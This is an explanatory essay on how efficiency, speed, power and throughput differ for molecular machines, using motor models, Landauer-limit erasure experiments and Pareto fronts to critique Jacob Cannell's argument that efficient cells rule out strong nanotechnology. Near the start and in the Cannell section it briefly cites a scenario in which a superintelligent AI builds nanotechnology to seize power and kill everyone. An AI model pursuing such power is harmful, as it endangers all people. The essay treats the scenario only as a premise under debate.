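# Near-limit efficiency and near-limit capability in arguments about nanotechnology

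## What efficiency, speed, power density and throughput measure

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed construction of machines and materials molecule by molecule, with every atom in a chosen place. Living cells already do something similar. Their ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, and their molecular motors haul cargo and pump ions. Researchers can therefore measure cells to help estimate how far a designed machine could outdo them. One line of argument starts from a cell's energy use, which raises the question of whether a cell that uses almost the least energy possible for each operation is also almost as good a machine as physics allows.

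People often use the word "nanotechnology" broadly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the field, notes that the broad usage includes carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunnelling microscopes, none of which can be programmed to manufacture large structures. The narrower idea goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman, who proposed in 1959 that systems of microscopic machines could build products atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler outlined a path to it in a 1981 paper and developed it further in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes the mature technology as "general purpose, high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing", which makes output per second part of the definition.

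The limits of nanomachines matter to arguments about AI because an AI far better than people at engineering might build them and use them to gain power. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts this and calls living organisms "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength". Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and the physics of computation, has argued that cells use so little energy per operation that even a superintelligent AI could not improve on them by much. Energy use, strength, speed and output have different units, and a machine can be close to the limit in one and far from it in another.

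### Units: kBT, the Landauer limit and ATP

Water molecules jostle everything inside a cell. The energy scale of these collisions is kBT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, or about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Course notes from the Neher Lab (2020) give this as 2.5 kilojoules per mole, or 4 piconewton-nanometres, which is the work done by a force of 4 piconewtons over one nanometre. Thermal collisions readily carry a molecule over an energy difference smaller than kBT, in either direction. A process runs reliably in one direction only if the energy drops by several kBT.

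The Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the minimum heat that a memory releases when it erases one bit, which means resetting the bit to a known state whatever it held before. This limit is kBT ln 2, or about 0.69 kBT, which is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, point out that a memory reaches the limit only when it erases the bit very slowly.

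Cells power much of their work with ATP, a small molecule that releases free energy (energy available to do work) when water splits it. The amount depends on the concentrations of ATP and its products. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, gives 40 to 60 kilojoules per mole under the conditions inside a cell, or about 20 kBT per molecule. The Neher Lab's notes give 12 kBT, which corresponds to the 30 kilojoules per mole released at standard concentrations and is too low for a living cell. At 20 kBT, one ATP molecule releases 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so a machine that runs on one watt uses roughly 10¹⁹ ATP molecules a second.

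One ATP therefore supplies roughly 30 times the Landauer limit. This ratio compares the energy from one fuel molecule with the minimum needed to erase one bit, so it doesn't measure waste. A motor that uses 20 kBT per cycle and stores 18 kBT wastes only 2 kBT, even though it uses roughly 30 times the Landauer limit.

### The quantities and their formulas

*Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (Brown and Sivak, 2019) reviews the usual measures of performance. If a machine spends free energy Δμ in one cycle and does useful work w, or stores free energy w, its thermodynamic efficiency is w/Δμ, a dimensionless number between 0 and 1. Dissipation is the remainder, Δμ − w, which is lost as heat.

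An efficiency figure depends on what is counted as output. Kinesin, a protein that tows cargo along filaments in the cell, moves 8 nanometres per step and normally uses one ATP for each. Against a force of 2 piconewtons it does 16 piconewton-nanometres of work per step, or 4 kBT, so its efficiency is 20% and it dissipates 16 kBT. With no opposing force, its efficiency is zero, even though it walks at its fastest and still delivers the cargo. For such cases Brown and Sivak also describe a "Stokes efficiency", which counts work against the drag of the surrounding fluid as useful.

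Speed, J, is the number of cycles one machine completes per second. Kinesin takes about 100 steps a second in the test tube, and ATP synthase, the rotary machine that makes most of a cell's ATP, can turn about 300 times a second. Machines that do the same job can differ a good deal in speed. According to BioNumbers, the enzyme that copies DNA adds 200 to 1,000 bases a second in *E. coli* and about 40 in human cells.

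A motor's power output, in watts, is its speed J times the work it does per cycle w, or P = J × w. Power is zero when the motor has no load, because w is zero, and also at stall, the load at which the motor stops, because J is zero. But the efficiency of a tightly coupled motor (one that cannot burn fuel without moving) approaches 100% as the motor nears stall.

Power density is power divided by volume or mass, in watts per cubic metre or per kilogram. A figure can refer to power delivered or power consumed, so it is necessary to check which is meant. *Life is widely—and plastically—dissipative*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, finds that power consumption per unit volume varies by more than seven orders of magnitude among cells, from microbes in ocean sediments to the flight muscle of the honeybee.

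Throughput is the total product a system makes per second, which equals the number of machines times the speed of each times the product per cycle. Yield is the product per unit of fuel or nutrient, regardless of how long it takes to make. Making an *E. coli* cell takes 10 to 50 billion ATP, according to BioNumbers, and the bacterium divides every 20 to 40 minutes in a rich medium. A bacterium that used the same ATP over a week would have the same yield but about one three-hundredth of the throughput.

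"Capability" serves below as the general word for how fast, how much or how strongly a system can act, whatever energy it spends.

### Two motors with the same efficiency

Suppose two motors each use one ATP per cycle and store 18 of the 20 kBT it releases. Each fills a cube 10 nanometres on a side, roughly the size of ATP synthase. One completes 10 cycles a second and the other completes 10,000.

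| Quantity | Slow motor | Fast motor |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90% | 90% |
| Dissipation per cycle | 2 kBT | 2 kBT |
| Yield (work per ATP) | 18 kBT | 18 kBT |
| Speed | 10 cycles/s | 10,000 cycles/s |
| Power delivered | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ W | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ W |
| Heat released per second | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ J |
| Power density | 0.72 MW/m³ | 720 MW/m³ |
| Throughput of a million motors | 10⁷ cycles/s | 10¹⁰ cycles/s |

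The two motors use the same amount of fuel for the same job and match on anything measured per cycle or per ATP, but they differ a thousandfold on anything measured per second. A builder could make up the lost throughput with a thousand times as many slow motors, but these would need a thousand times the space and material, so the power density would not change.

Thermodynamics permits such a pair. In both motors, the free energy left over after doing work on the load, 2 kBT per cycle, is the driving force that pushes the cycle forward. The cycle's speed also depends on energy barriers, friction and structure, which together set the motor's kinetic prefactor, the rate at which it would cycle with ample driving force. The slow motor's prefactor is a thousand times smaller than the fast motor's.

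No redesign of the slow motor could get more than 20 kBT of work from each ATP. The motor is already 90% efficient, so its work per ATP could rise by at most one ninth. That efficiency figure implies no limit on the motor's speed.

### The Pareto front

Efficiency and speed are still linked, because a given machine usually wastes more energy per cycle when it runs faster. The standard way to describe such a trade-off is the Pareto front, the set of designs in which no measure can improve unless another gets worse.

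Designs can be compared on a chart with time per operation on the horizontal axis and energy per operation on the vertical axis. Each point is a design run in a particular way, and points lower and further left are better. The front is the lower-left boundary of the attainable points. An engineer can reduce the energy or time of a design above the front without increasing the other, but once the design is on the front, any reduction in time requires more energy.

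A recent experiment on memory erasure supplies real numbers for the chart. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a microscopic springy beam that vibrates about 1,000 times a second in air. An electrical feedback loop gave it two resting positions, which stood for 0 and 1, and erasure meant bringing the tip to a chosen one within a time τ. For slow erasures the work followed

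W = kBT (ln 2 + B/τ),

with B equal to about 4.2 vibration periods under a simple procedure. An erasure that lasts 100 periods then costs 0.74 kBT, 6% above the Landauer limit, and one that lasts 10 periods costs 1.11 kBT, 60% above it. On the chart this is a curve that drops steeply from the upper left and flattens out towards 0.69 kBT on the right. The formula fails for erasures shorter than about two periods, when the beam has no time to shed its heat. There a neural network, which the team trained on a simulation of the beam, found much better procedures; for erasures of one period they needed a quarter of the work of the simple one.

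So a device can come very close to the minimum energy and still lie off the front. Proesmans and colleagues give a clear case. They calculated the least work for erasing a bit in a given time when friction dominates the motion, as it does for a small bead in water, and obtained

ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kBT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ),

where Var(x) is the variance of the bead's position (in effect the square of the bit's size) and D is its diffusion coefficient. Earlier experiments had approached the Landauer limit with slow erasures. In three of them, the energy spent above the limit was still three to six times the optimum. Since that excess shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, better control could have made the same slow erasures three to six times faster for the same energy.

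A machine can also lie exactly on a front and have almost any absolute output. *Universal Pareto fronts and trade-off relations in multi-objective optimization of thermal machines* (Almanza-Marrero, Roldán and Manzano, 2026) derives the front between power and efficiency for machines whose flows are proportional to the forces that drive them. If p is the power as a fraction of the machine's own maximum, the efficiency, as a fraction of the thermodynamic limit, is at most (1 + √(1 − p))/2. A machine at 90% of the limit therefore delivers no more than 36% of its maximum power. The curve is the same for all such machines, and published data from engines as different as a single atom and a nuclear power plant fall within it. The maximum power itself varies between machines, rising with the square of the force that feeds the machine and in proportion to how freely the input flows. The paper compares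 this to a watermill, whose builder cannot choose the river or the height of the fall. Two mills can therefore be at the same point on the curve even if one grinds a thousand times as much corn as the other.

### Limits from physical law and limits of a design class

In the erasure formula, the ln 2 term follows from the second law of thermodynamics and applies to every possible memory at that temperature, whereas B depends on the kind of device and how it is controlled. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) calls the corresponding quantity a "system-dependent constant". For the bead, B depends on the size of the bit and on friction. For the vibrating beam, Barros and colleagues found in simulations that less damping reduced the energy needed for fast erasure, while the minimum stayed at ln 2.

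Physical law may also set a minimum time for erasure. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, solved an idealised model in which the presence or absence of a single quantum particle stores the bit. Their result suggests that the shortest erasure time is about ħ/kBT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At room temperature that is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and one vibration of the beam takes about forty billion times as long. No law of nature requires erasure to be as slow as the beam, but how close a practical device could get to the minimum time is an open question.

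The machines of a cell are also a design class. They are mostly folded proteins that work in water and run on ATP or ion gradients. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* puts the forces that hold a folded protein together at no more than a tenth of the strength of the bonds in diamond. A limit set by those weak forces applies to protein machines but would not apply to machines made of a stiffer material. It can still hold in practice until someone learns how to build them.

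Brown and Sivak put the efficiency of ATP synthase at about 90% in animal mitochondria. The second law of thermodynamics limits the efficiency of ATP synthase and any successor to 100%. ATP synthase makes 300 turns a second, but that is the speed of one particular protein assembly, and a different machine with the same efficiency could be slower or faster.

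## The argument from efficient cells to weak nanotechnology

Cannell set out his argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had predicted for years that an AI slightly smarter than people could make itself far smarter, invent powerful nanotechnology and kill everyone within days or even hours. The prediction relies partly on evolution having left a lot of room for improvement. Yudkowsky accepts that ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient, but has written that "biology is simply not that efficient", giving the human brain as his main example. Cannell replied that cells already work about as efficiently as physics allows.

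### The premises

Only one paragraph of the essay deals with nanotechnology. Cannell explained some of its terms in replies to other LessWrong users, and with those explanations added the argument goes as follows:

1. Cells copy their DNA with close to the minimum energy, and they rearrange matter in general with close to the minimum energy.
2. Thermodynamic efficiency is "the dominant constraint" on machines that copy themselves, and on nanorobots in general.
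3. Biology is therefore already Pareto optimal there.
4. Strong nanotechnology would consist of artificial cells that do everything living cells do, but better by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
5. So no superintelligence could build strong nanotechnology.

The essay's wording is narrower in places. It concludes that no superintelligence will create strong nanotechnology that "significantly improves on the thermodynamic efficiency of biology", and it describes biology as "near pareto-optimal in that regard". When a reader questioned this, Cannell specified that he meant the efficiency of cells "as replicators and nanobots". Read literally, these are all claims about energy.

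Cannell made a broader claim in a LessWrong discussion about whether biology finds the best possible designs. He wrote that strong nanotechnology could replicate "Much faster and using Much less energy". If cells are Pareto optimal, he added, only weak nanotechnology is possible, and that is just bioengineering by another name. He compared cells to chip manufacturing processes. Every few years chipmakers introduce a new process that can do nearly everything the older one does, only better, so an old process such as the 32-nanometre one is not Pareto optimal. He thought cells resemble the last process that physics allows, in that an engineer could rearrange the components but could not make them much better.

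The argument does not extend to other dangers from AI. In his essay, Cannell accepts that an AI could kill many people with an engineered virus, although he expects that wiping out humanity this way would be very hard. LessWrong users were still citing the essay in comments in June and August 2025, and no newer statement of the nanotechnology argument seems to have replaced it.

### Copying as erasure

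The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, whereas cells copy information and build things with it. Cannell connected the two by arguing that every copy erases something. Suppose a memory has two slots, and a machine copies slot A into slot B. This erases whatever slot B held before, so the machine must release heat. Swapping the contents of the two slots could avoid the heat because no information is lost, but it wouldn't produce a copy.

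He applied the same reasoning to matter. In his example, a machine writes a picture of the Mona Lisa into a grid of atoms, each in one of two states. The atoms start in a random pattern. The machine can either store that pattern, and keep storing such junk forever, or discard it into its surroundings as heat. The same goes for a cell that makes RNA, the working copy of a gene. Four kinds of building block, called nucleotides, drift around at random, and an enzyme has to add one particular kind to the chain next. Picking one kind out of four amounts to 2 bits.

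This is a reasonable application of the second law of thermodynamics, but it sets a minimum of only 1.4 kBT for 2 bits. By Cannell's figure, a cell uses one ATP, or about 20 kBT, for each nucleotide, which is 14 times as much. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that one ATP releases almost 30 times the Landauer limit for a single bit, and concluded that in theory a machine could copy with a tenth of the energy.

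Cannell suspected that this objection confused the limit for reliable operations with the limit for unreliable ones. As his earlier essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) explains, thermal collisions can flip a bit unless an energy barrier protects it, and a higher barrier makes errors rarer. Cannell puts the energy of a practical operation between 0.1 electronvolts, with many errors, and 1 electronvolt, with very few (4 to 40 kBT). The energy from one ATP molecule falls in the middle of this range. At a barrier of 20 kBT, roughly one attempt in 500 million goes wrong.

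This explains why a fast and accurate machine might use 20 kBT, but it does not make 20 kBT a physical minimum. A device can have a high barrier without losing the barrier's energy as heat if it raises and lowers the barrier slowly enough. In slow erasures, the vibrating beam of Barros and colleagues came within 6% of the Landauer limit. A cell probably uses its extra energy for speed and accuracy, but we can't determine from the Landauer limit whether any machine could get more speed and accuracy from the same energy.

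### From one operation to a whole cell

Cannell also considered a whole bacterium, *E. coli*, which releases about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ watts of heat and, in the estimate he used, takes 2,400 seconds to copy itself. It therefore releases 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per copy, enough to erase about 10¹¹ bits. Experimental estimates of the information in a bacterium range from 10¹¹ to 10¹³ bits, and Cannell took the match with the lower end as a sign that the cell uses close to the minimum energy.

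One critic objected that this kind of count specifies the cell's exact physical state at one moment, whereas a bacterium only has to build a working copy, in which many of the molecules could be in different places. Cannell accepted that the count was too high, but only by one or a few orders of magnitude.

That is a lot of uncertainty for an argument that cells are near a minimum. The cell can't be erasing 10¹³ bits, because the Landauer limit would then require about a hundred times as much heat as it gives off. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million base pairs, or 9 million bits, and if only those bits counted, the cell would be releasing more than 10,000 times the minimum. The true number is presumably in between, since a cell also has to make proteins and membranes in the right proportions, but the fact that 10¹¹ bits would match the cell's heat is little evidence that it erases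 that many. Another participant offered better support, citing a calculation by the physicist Jeremy England that puts the heat from a dividing bacterium at less than six times its minimum.

A cell's total energy use also depends on how many operations it performs. Cannell gave the example of two circuits that both add 32-bit numbers, one with 100,000 logic gates and the other with 100 million. Their gates are equally efficient, but the larger circuit uses far more energy. He called this circuit efficiency and mostly left it out, because it is harder to analyse and largely independent of the energy per operation. But a designer could save energy by cutting out operations even if each one already used the minimum possible energy.

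### How far to trust evolution

Cannell's confidence also comes from a general view of evolution. "If you think you found a design flaw, you are probably wrong," he wrote, and one of his examples was the human retina. Its nerve cells lie in front of the light detectors, an arrangement that looks like a mistake but saves space and gives the eye room to compress the image before sending it to the brain.

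Other participants thought evolution was good at finding the best design among those similar to an existing one, but poor at finding very different designs. A mutation changes DNA only slightly, and natural selection keeps the change only if the organism does well at once. One of them pointed out that no animal gets energy from its food by nuclear fusion, which would release vastly more than digestion does, and that no small change to a digestive tract is a step towards a fusion reactor. Cannell answered that fusion may be impossible for a machine the size of a cell. That may well be true, but the general point doesn't depend on fusion. Evolution's record is good evidence that small changes to a cell won't improve it much, but weaker evidence about machines that no series of useful mutations could produce.

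One participant suspected that scientists write papers when they find that biology is optimal but not when they find that it isn't. Cannell thought they were more likely to publish findings of inefficiency, since waste in a process under strong selection would surprise people. He mentioned papers he had come across on an apparently inefficient enzyme in photosynthesis. If that enzyme is as wasteful as it seems, one of the most important reactions in biology is a counterexample to his general view.

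### Birds, jets and a designer's goals

An engineer would seldom want a machine that does exactly what a cell does. In the LessWrong discussion, a graduate student in biomedical engineering suggested that a more natural test would be whether a self-replicating nanorobot could make biodiesel more efficiently than a genetically engineered *E. coli*. The student was 75% confident that nobody could make RNA from DNA with much less energy than cells use, but thought this had little bearing on what nanomachines could do for medicine or industry.

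Cannell replied that human uses of biology were irrelevant because the claim concerned only biological goals. This restriction makes the claim easier to defend but less useful. Yudkowsky's scenario involves an AI trying to build factories and weapons, and a machine could be much better than a cell at building either without being better at achieving biological goals.

Kokotajlo had made a related point in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, that evolution tends to produce efficient, complicated designs even where a simple, inefficient one would serve human purposes almost as well, or better. Aircraft are the standard example, which the LessWrong user Vaniver raised with Cannell in a comment on *Brain Efficiency*. Vaniver wrote that an efficiency is a ratio, so a design that is excellent by one denominator can be poor by another. Birds fly a long way per calorie, but calories from petroleum are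 cheap, so an inefficient plane can still be the cheaper way to travel. The plane is also far better if the goal is to get from New York to London quickly.

Measurements of flight support this. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* compares flyers by the mass they move, times the distance, per joule. An albatross manages 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule and a Boeing 747-400 manages 0.39 to 0.83, so the bird is roughly two to eight times as efficient. But the 747 moves far more mass times distance per second. Fully loaded, it weighs nearly 400 tonnes and cruises at about 250 metres per second, for a throughput of about 10⁸ kilogram-metres per second. A 9-kilogram albatross flying at 15 metres per second has a throughput of about 135. The 747 achieves more than 700,000 times the bird's throughput, despite its lower efficiency, by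 burning fuel at a rate no bird could match.

Cannell's answer to Vaniver was about computers, the subject of that essay. He wrote that electricity is cheap but not free. Running an AI with human-level abilities on the hardware of the time might take about a kilowatt, which he priced at $2,000 a year with cooling, and world power production is hard to expand quickly. He called energy "always an engineering constraint" but probably not a "taut constraint" on the first such AIs, meaning that it would not be the factor that limited them.

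Readers of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* raised the same objection again. One asked why energy efficiency should matter more than "physical tasks/second", and why an AI couldn't simply use more energy and materials. Another observed that nuclear bombs are dangerous even though they are far less efficient than a theoretical antimatter bomb. Cannell agreed that brute force can overcome efficiency limits "somewhat", but maintained that energy would be a binding constraint for a superintelligence because it would need enormous amounts of computation. He saw no need to defend his choice of measure, because Yudkowsky already agreed that thermodynamic efficiency was important. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, but it gives other readers no reason to think that a limit on energy per operation also limits tasks per second.

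### What a Pareto claim rules out

The logical difficulty is easiest to see with two measures, the time t a machine takes to copy itself and the energy E it uses to do so. If a design is on the Pareto front for these two measures, no rival can be faster without using more energy. Any number of rivals can still be faster if they use more energy.

Strong nanotechnology, as Cannell defined it in the LessWrong discussion, would be much faster than cells and use much less energy. So if cells are on the Pareto front for time and energy, strong nanotechnology is impossible by definition. This would not rule out every alternative to bioengineering. A machine that copied itself a hundred times faster than a bacterium but used three times the energy would not count as strong nanotechnology in this sense, but it could still be very dangerous.

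However, Cannell's evidence covers only energy use, and a cell can use close to the minimum energy without being on the front. The table shows which rivals would be ruled out if a cell used 10% more energy than the minimum, and which would be ruled out if it were on the front.

| Rival design | Time per copy | Energy per copy | Excluded if the cell is within 10% of the minimum energy? | Excluded if the cell is on the front? |
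|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster and much cheaper | 1/100 of the cell's | 1/100 of the cell's | Yes | Yes |
| Same speed, much cheaper | Same | 1/100 of the cell's | Yes | Yes |
| Much faster, same energy | 1/100 of the cell's | Same | No | Yes |
| Much faster, more energy | 1/100 of the cell's | 3 times the cell's | No | No |

A cell near the minimum energy could therefore be a long way from the front. For example, the slower of the two imaginary 90%-efficient motors is close to the energy limit, but the other motor is just as efficient and faster. Even a cell that used exactly the minimum energy would be on the front only if no other design using the same energy were faster.

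This step is easy to miss because the phrase "in that regard" is ambiguous. If it refers only to thermodynamic efficiency, then "Pareto optimal" just means "as efficient as possible". The essay's literal conclusion that nobody will greatly improve on the efficiency of cells then follows, but it doesn't cover speed. If the phrase covers speed as well, the conclusion is much stronger, and the evidence from DNA copying no longer supports it.

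Designs that use close to the minimum energy may even be the ones that need the least extra energy to speed up. Barros and colleagues measured how the energy needed to erase memory varies with speed. Erasing in 10 vibrations instead of 100 is ten times faster but takes only 50% more energy, because the curve is nearly flat close to the minimum. Cells may not follow the same curve, but inferring a speed limit from their near-minimal energy use requires showing that their curve is steep.

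Demonstrating Pareto optimality takes more work than comparing performance with one limit. A participant in the LessWrong discussion cited *Motile curved bacteria are Pareto-optimal*, which combines data on the shapes of many species with simulations of how well different shapes perform. It scores each shape on how efficiently it swims, how well it follows chemical signals and how easy it is to build. All but two of the species were on the Pareto front. The method works because the researchers chose their measures in advance and could simulate shapes that no bacterium has. An equivalent study of replicating machines would have to survey artificial cells that nobody knows how to design yet.

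Bacteria of different shapes can all be Pareto optimal, even though some swim much better than others. Long straight rods, for example, are notably slow swimmers, but they hold their course better when the surrounding liquid jostles them. The more measures a Pareto claim covers, the easier it is for a design to qualify, because being the best on any one of them is enough. Cells also repair themselves, tolerate changing conditions and live on common chemicals. If all of these abilities count as measures, cells may well be on the Pareto front, but a designer who needs none of them could give them up in exchange for speed.

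### Energy as the binding constraint

Cannell's premise that thermodynamic efficiency is the dominant constraint on replicators could repair the argument. If a machine needs energy E to copy itself and can obtain power P, copying takes at least E/P seconds. If the surroundings fix P, and E is already close to its minimum, no redesign can make copying much faster.

A machine that lives on the sunlight falling on a fixed area might be in that position once it captures nearly all of the light, but a machine surrounded by concentrated fuel might not be, because its P depends on how fast it can take in and use the fuel. A different design could raise P tenfold and let the machine copy itself in a tenth of the time with no change in E. The argument therefore has to assume that energy limits replication before anything else does, including raw materials and the speed of the machine's own parts.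 The essay asserts this for nanomachines without giving evidence, and in the case of computers, Cannell himself thinks energy would not be the limiting factor for the first human-level AIs.

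## How running faster costs efficiency

Efficiency and speed conflict, and finite-time thermodynamics, the physics of processes that must finish in a limited time, gives formulas for the conflict. But each formula describes how one machine responds to a change of load or pace, and some machines lose far more efficiency than others when they speed up. Cannell's argument would be stronger if near-perfect efficiency forced a machine to be slow, or if speeding up such a machine always took a lot of energy.

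### Why a perfectly efficient machine stands still

A molecular machine stops making progress as soon as nothing pushes it, because friction far outweighs inertia. Brown and Sivak calculate that the ratio is about a hundred million to one for kinesin moving through water. Collisions with water molecules also knock the motor backwards as well as forwards. In principle, the motor can reverse every forward step, turning spent fuel back into ATP, and experimenters have run ATP synthase in both directions.

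The motor makes progress only because forward steps outnumber backward ones. For a tightly coupled motor that completes each cycle in a single step, the ratio is

forward rate / backward rate = exp(F/kBT), with F = Δμ − w,

where Δμ is the free energy from the fuel, w is the work done on the load, and F is the driving force. A driving force of 5 kBT gives about 150 forward steps for each backward one. At 1 kBT the ratio is 2.7, and at 0.1 kBT it is 1.1.

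The efficiency is w/Δμ, which equals 1 − F/Δμ, so it reaches 100% only when F is zero. The ratio of forward to backward steps is then exactly 1. The motor still moves back and forth, but its net speed and power are zero. A motor must therefore waste some free energy to make net progress.

With a driving force of 0.1 kBT, a motor takes about 21 steps forwards for every 19 backwards. This ratio does not determine how often the steps occur, so those 40 steps could take a minute or a microsecond.

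### Jacobi's theorem

The physicist Moritz von Jacobi worked out the simplest trade-off between power and efficiency around 1840, for electrical devices. Van den Broeck, Kumar and Lindenberg (2012), in *Efficiency of isothermal molecular machines at maximum power*, explain that the same result holds for any engine close to equilibrium, where speed is proportional to driving force:

J = L(Δμ − w).

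The constant L describes how readily the particular motor moves. The power is then

P = Jw = L(Δμ − w)w.

To find the peak between no load and stall, set the derivative with respect to w to zero:

L(Δμ − 2w) = 0, so w = Δμ/2.

The efficiency at maximum power is therefore 1/2, whatever the value of L.

A battery is the classic example. Suppose it supplies 12 volts and has an internal resistance of 1 ohm. A 1-ohm lamp draws 6 amps and receives 36 watts, but another 36 watts heat the battery, so the efficiency is 50%. A 9-ohm lamp draws 1.2 amps, which raises the efficiency to 90% but reduces the lamp's power to 13 watts.

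For any such machine P/Pmax = 4η(1 − η), where η is the efficiency. This is another form of the front of Almanza-Marrero and colleagues. At 90% efficiency, the machine delivers 36% of its maximum power and runs at 10% of its unloaded speed. At 99% efficiency, it delivers 4% of the maximum power and runs at 1% of the unloaded speed. If cells worked like this, their high efficiency would mean that they were running far below their top speed.

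Heat engines have a similar tradeoff between speed and efficiency. An ordinary engine running between a hot source at temperature Th and a cold sink at Tc can approach the Carnot limit on efficiency, 1 − Tc/Th, only by running more and more slowly. In 1975 F. L. Curzon and B. Ahlborn calculated that a simple model engine delivers its maximum power at a lower efficiency, 1 − √(Tc/Th).

Molecular motors convert one form of free energy into another instead of turning heat into work, so the Carnot limit does not apply to them. Heat spreads so quickly over a few nanometres that any useful temperature difference would vanish before the motor completed a cycle. Without a temperature difference, the Carnot limit would be zero, yet ATP synthase is about 90% efficient.

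### A motor that runs on ATP

A stepping motor's speed is proportional to the driving force only when that force is small compared with kBT. One ATP supplies about 20 kBT, so a motor can be far from equilibrium, where this proportionality need not hold.

In the simplest model of such a motor, forward steps occur at a fixed rate k whatever the load, and the load only makes backward steps more frequent. The net speed is then

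J = k[1 − exp(−(Δμ − w)/kBT)].

The table shows the results for Δμ = 20 kBT, with power in units of k·kBT. For a motor with k = 100 steps a second, one unit is 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts.

| Work per step, w | Driving force | Efficiency | Forward steps per backward step | Speed as a share of k | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kBT | 10 kBT | 50% | 22,000 | nearly 100% | 10.0 |
| 17 kBT | 3 kBT | 85% | 20 | 95% | 16.2 |
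| 18 kBT | 2 kBT | 90% | 7.4 | 86% | 15.6 |
| 19 kBT | 1 kBT | 95% | 2.7 | 63% | 12.0 |
| 19.9 kBT | 0.1 kBT | 99.5% | 1.1 | 9.5% | 1.9 |

With a load of 10 kBT, the motor hardly ever steps backwards and runs almost as fast as it can. A heavier load costs little speed at first, so the power rises. Once the driving force falls to a few kBT, backward steps become common and the speed drops quickly. The power peaks where

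exp((Δμ − w)/kBT) = 1 + w/kBT,

which gives w = 17.1 kBT and an efficiency of 85.5%.

At 90% efficiency, this motor delivers 96% of its maximum power, compared with 36% in Jacobi's case. Lowering the load until efficiency falls to 50% raises its speed by only 16%, because the motor is already close to k. A designer who wanted a hundred times the speed would have to raise k.

The last few percent of efficiency are expensive, though. Going from 95% to 99.5% cuts the power by 84%.

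### Where the load acts

The model above is favourable to efficient motors because its load affects only the backward step. A real load can also slow the forward step.

A motor has to cross an energy barrier to move from one resting position to the next, and it relies on thermal collisions to get over the top. If the top of the barrier is right at the start of the step, the motor has done almost no work against the load when it gets there, so the forward rate stays the same as the load grows. If the top is at the end of the step, collisions have to supply the barrier's energy plus all the work against the load, so the forward rate falls exponentially as the load grows.

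The load distribution factor, δ, is the fraction of the step that lies before the top of the barrier. With it, the speed becomes

J = k[exp(−δw/kBT) − exp(−(Δμ − (1 − δ)w)/kBT)],

where k is now the forward rate without a load. Setting δ = 0 gives back the earlier formula. Tu (2012), in *Bounds and phase diagram of efficiency at maximum power*, derived the full range of efficiencies at maximum power for this kind of motor. For a fuel that supplies 20 kBT, the results are:

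| Load distribution factor, δ | Work per step at maximum power | Efficiency at maximum power | Maximum power (k·kBT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1 kBT | 85.5% | 16.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 kBT | 50% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 kBT | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 kBT | 5% | 0.37 |

At the loads in the lower three rows, backward steps are so rare that the power is close to kw·exp(−δw/kBT), which peaks at w = kBT/δ. A motor with δ = 1 therefore produces the most power against a load of only 1 kBT, where it wastes 19 of its 20 kBT per step.

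A more energetic fuel can even lower the efficiency at maximum power. Van den Broeck and colleagues calculate that a motor with δ = 0.1 is 69% efficient at maximum power when its fuel supplies about 10 kBT, which corresponds to a driving force of 3.2 kBT. With twice as much energy from the fuel, the efficiency is 50%. A barrier near the start of a forward step is near the end of a backward one, so a motor that is efficient at maximum power in one direction is inefficient in the other. If the driving force is so large that the barrier no longer matters, only drag limits the speed, so Jacobi's straight line applies again and the efficiency at maximum power is 50%.

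Tu suggests that natural selection favoured motors with small δ because a motor that wasted most of its fuel would put the organism at a disadvantage, and notes that most experiments on kinesin and myosin indicate a δ below 0.1. Tu's explanation assumes that cells run their motors at maximum power, which is not obvious. Van den Broeck and colleagues leave open whether maximum power is the right standard. Brown and Sivak also point out that the best barrier position depends on the details when a cycle has several stages, so no single position is best for every machine.

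Under these formulas, a motor's efficiency does not determine how close it is to its own maximum power, let alone how it compares with a motor of another design. Suppose a motor stores 18 of the 20 kBT from each ATP, an efficiency of 90%. If it follows the model with δ = 0, it delivers 96% of its maximum power. If drag alone limits its speed, it delivers 36%. If δ = 1, it delivers less than a millionth.

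### The cost of erasing a bit quickly

Memory devices follow Jacobi's straight line more closely than the ATP motor does. As with the vibrating beam, a slow erasure that lasts a time τ uses energy equal to the Landauer limit plus an excess C/τ, where C depends on the device. For a bead in water, the excess comes from friction. A bead moved a distance Δx in a time τ meets a drag force proportional to Δx/τ. The energy lost is this force times the distance, or the friction coefficient times (Δx)²/τ. This loss produces the term Var(x)/(Dτ) in the limits that Proesmans and colleagues derived.

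The number of erasures per second is 1/τ, so the excess energy per erasure is proportional to speed. In Jacobi's motor, the waste per cycle equals the driving force, J/L, so it is also proportional to speed. In both cases, a machine that runs ten times faster wastes ten times as much energy per operation.

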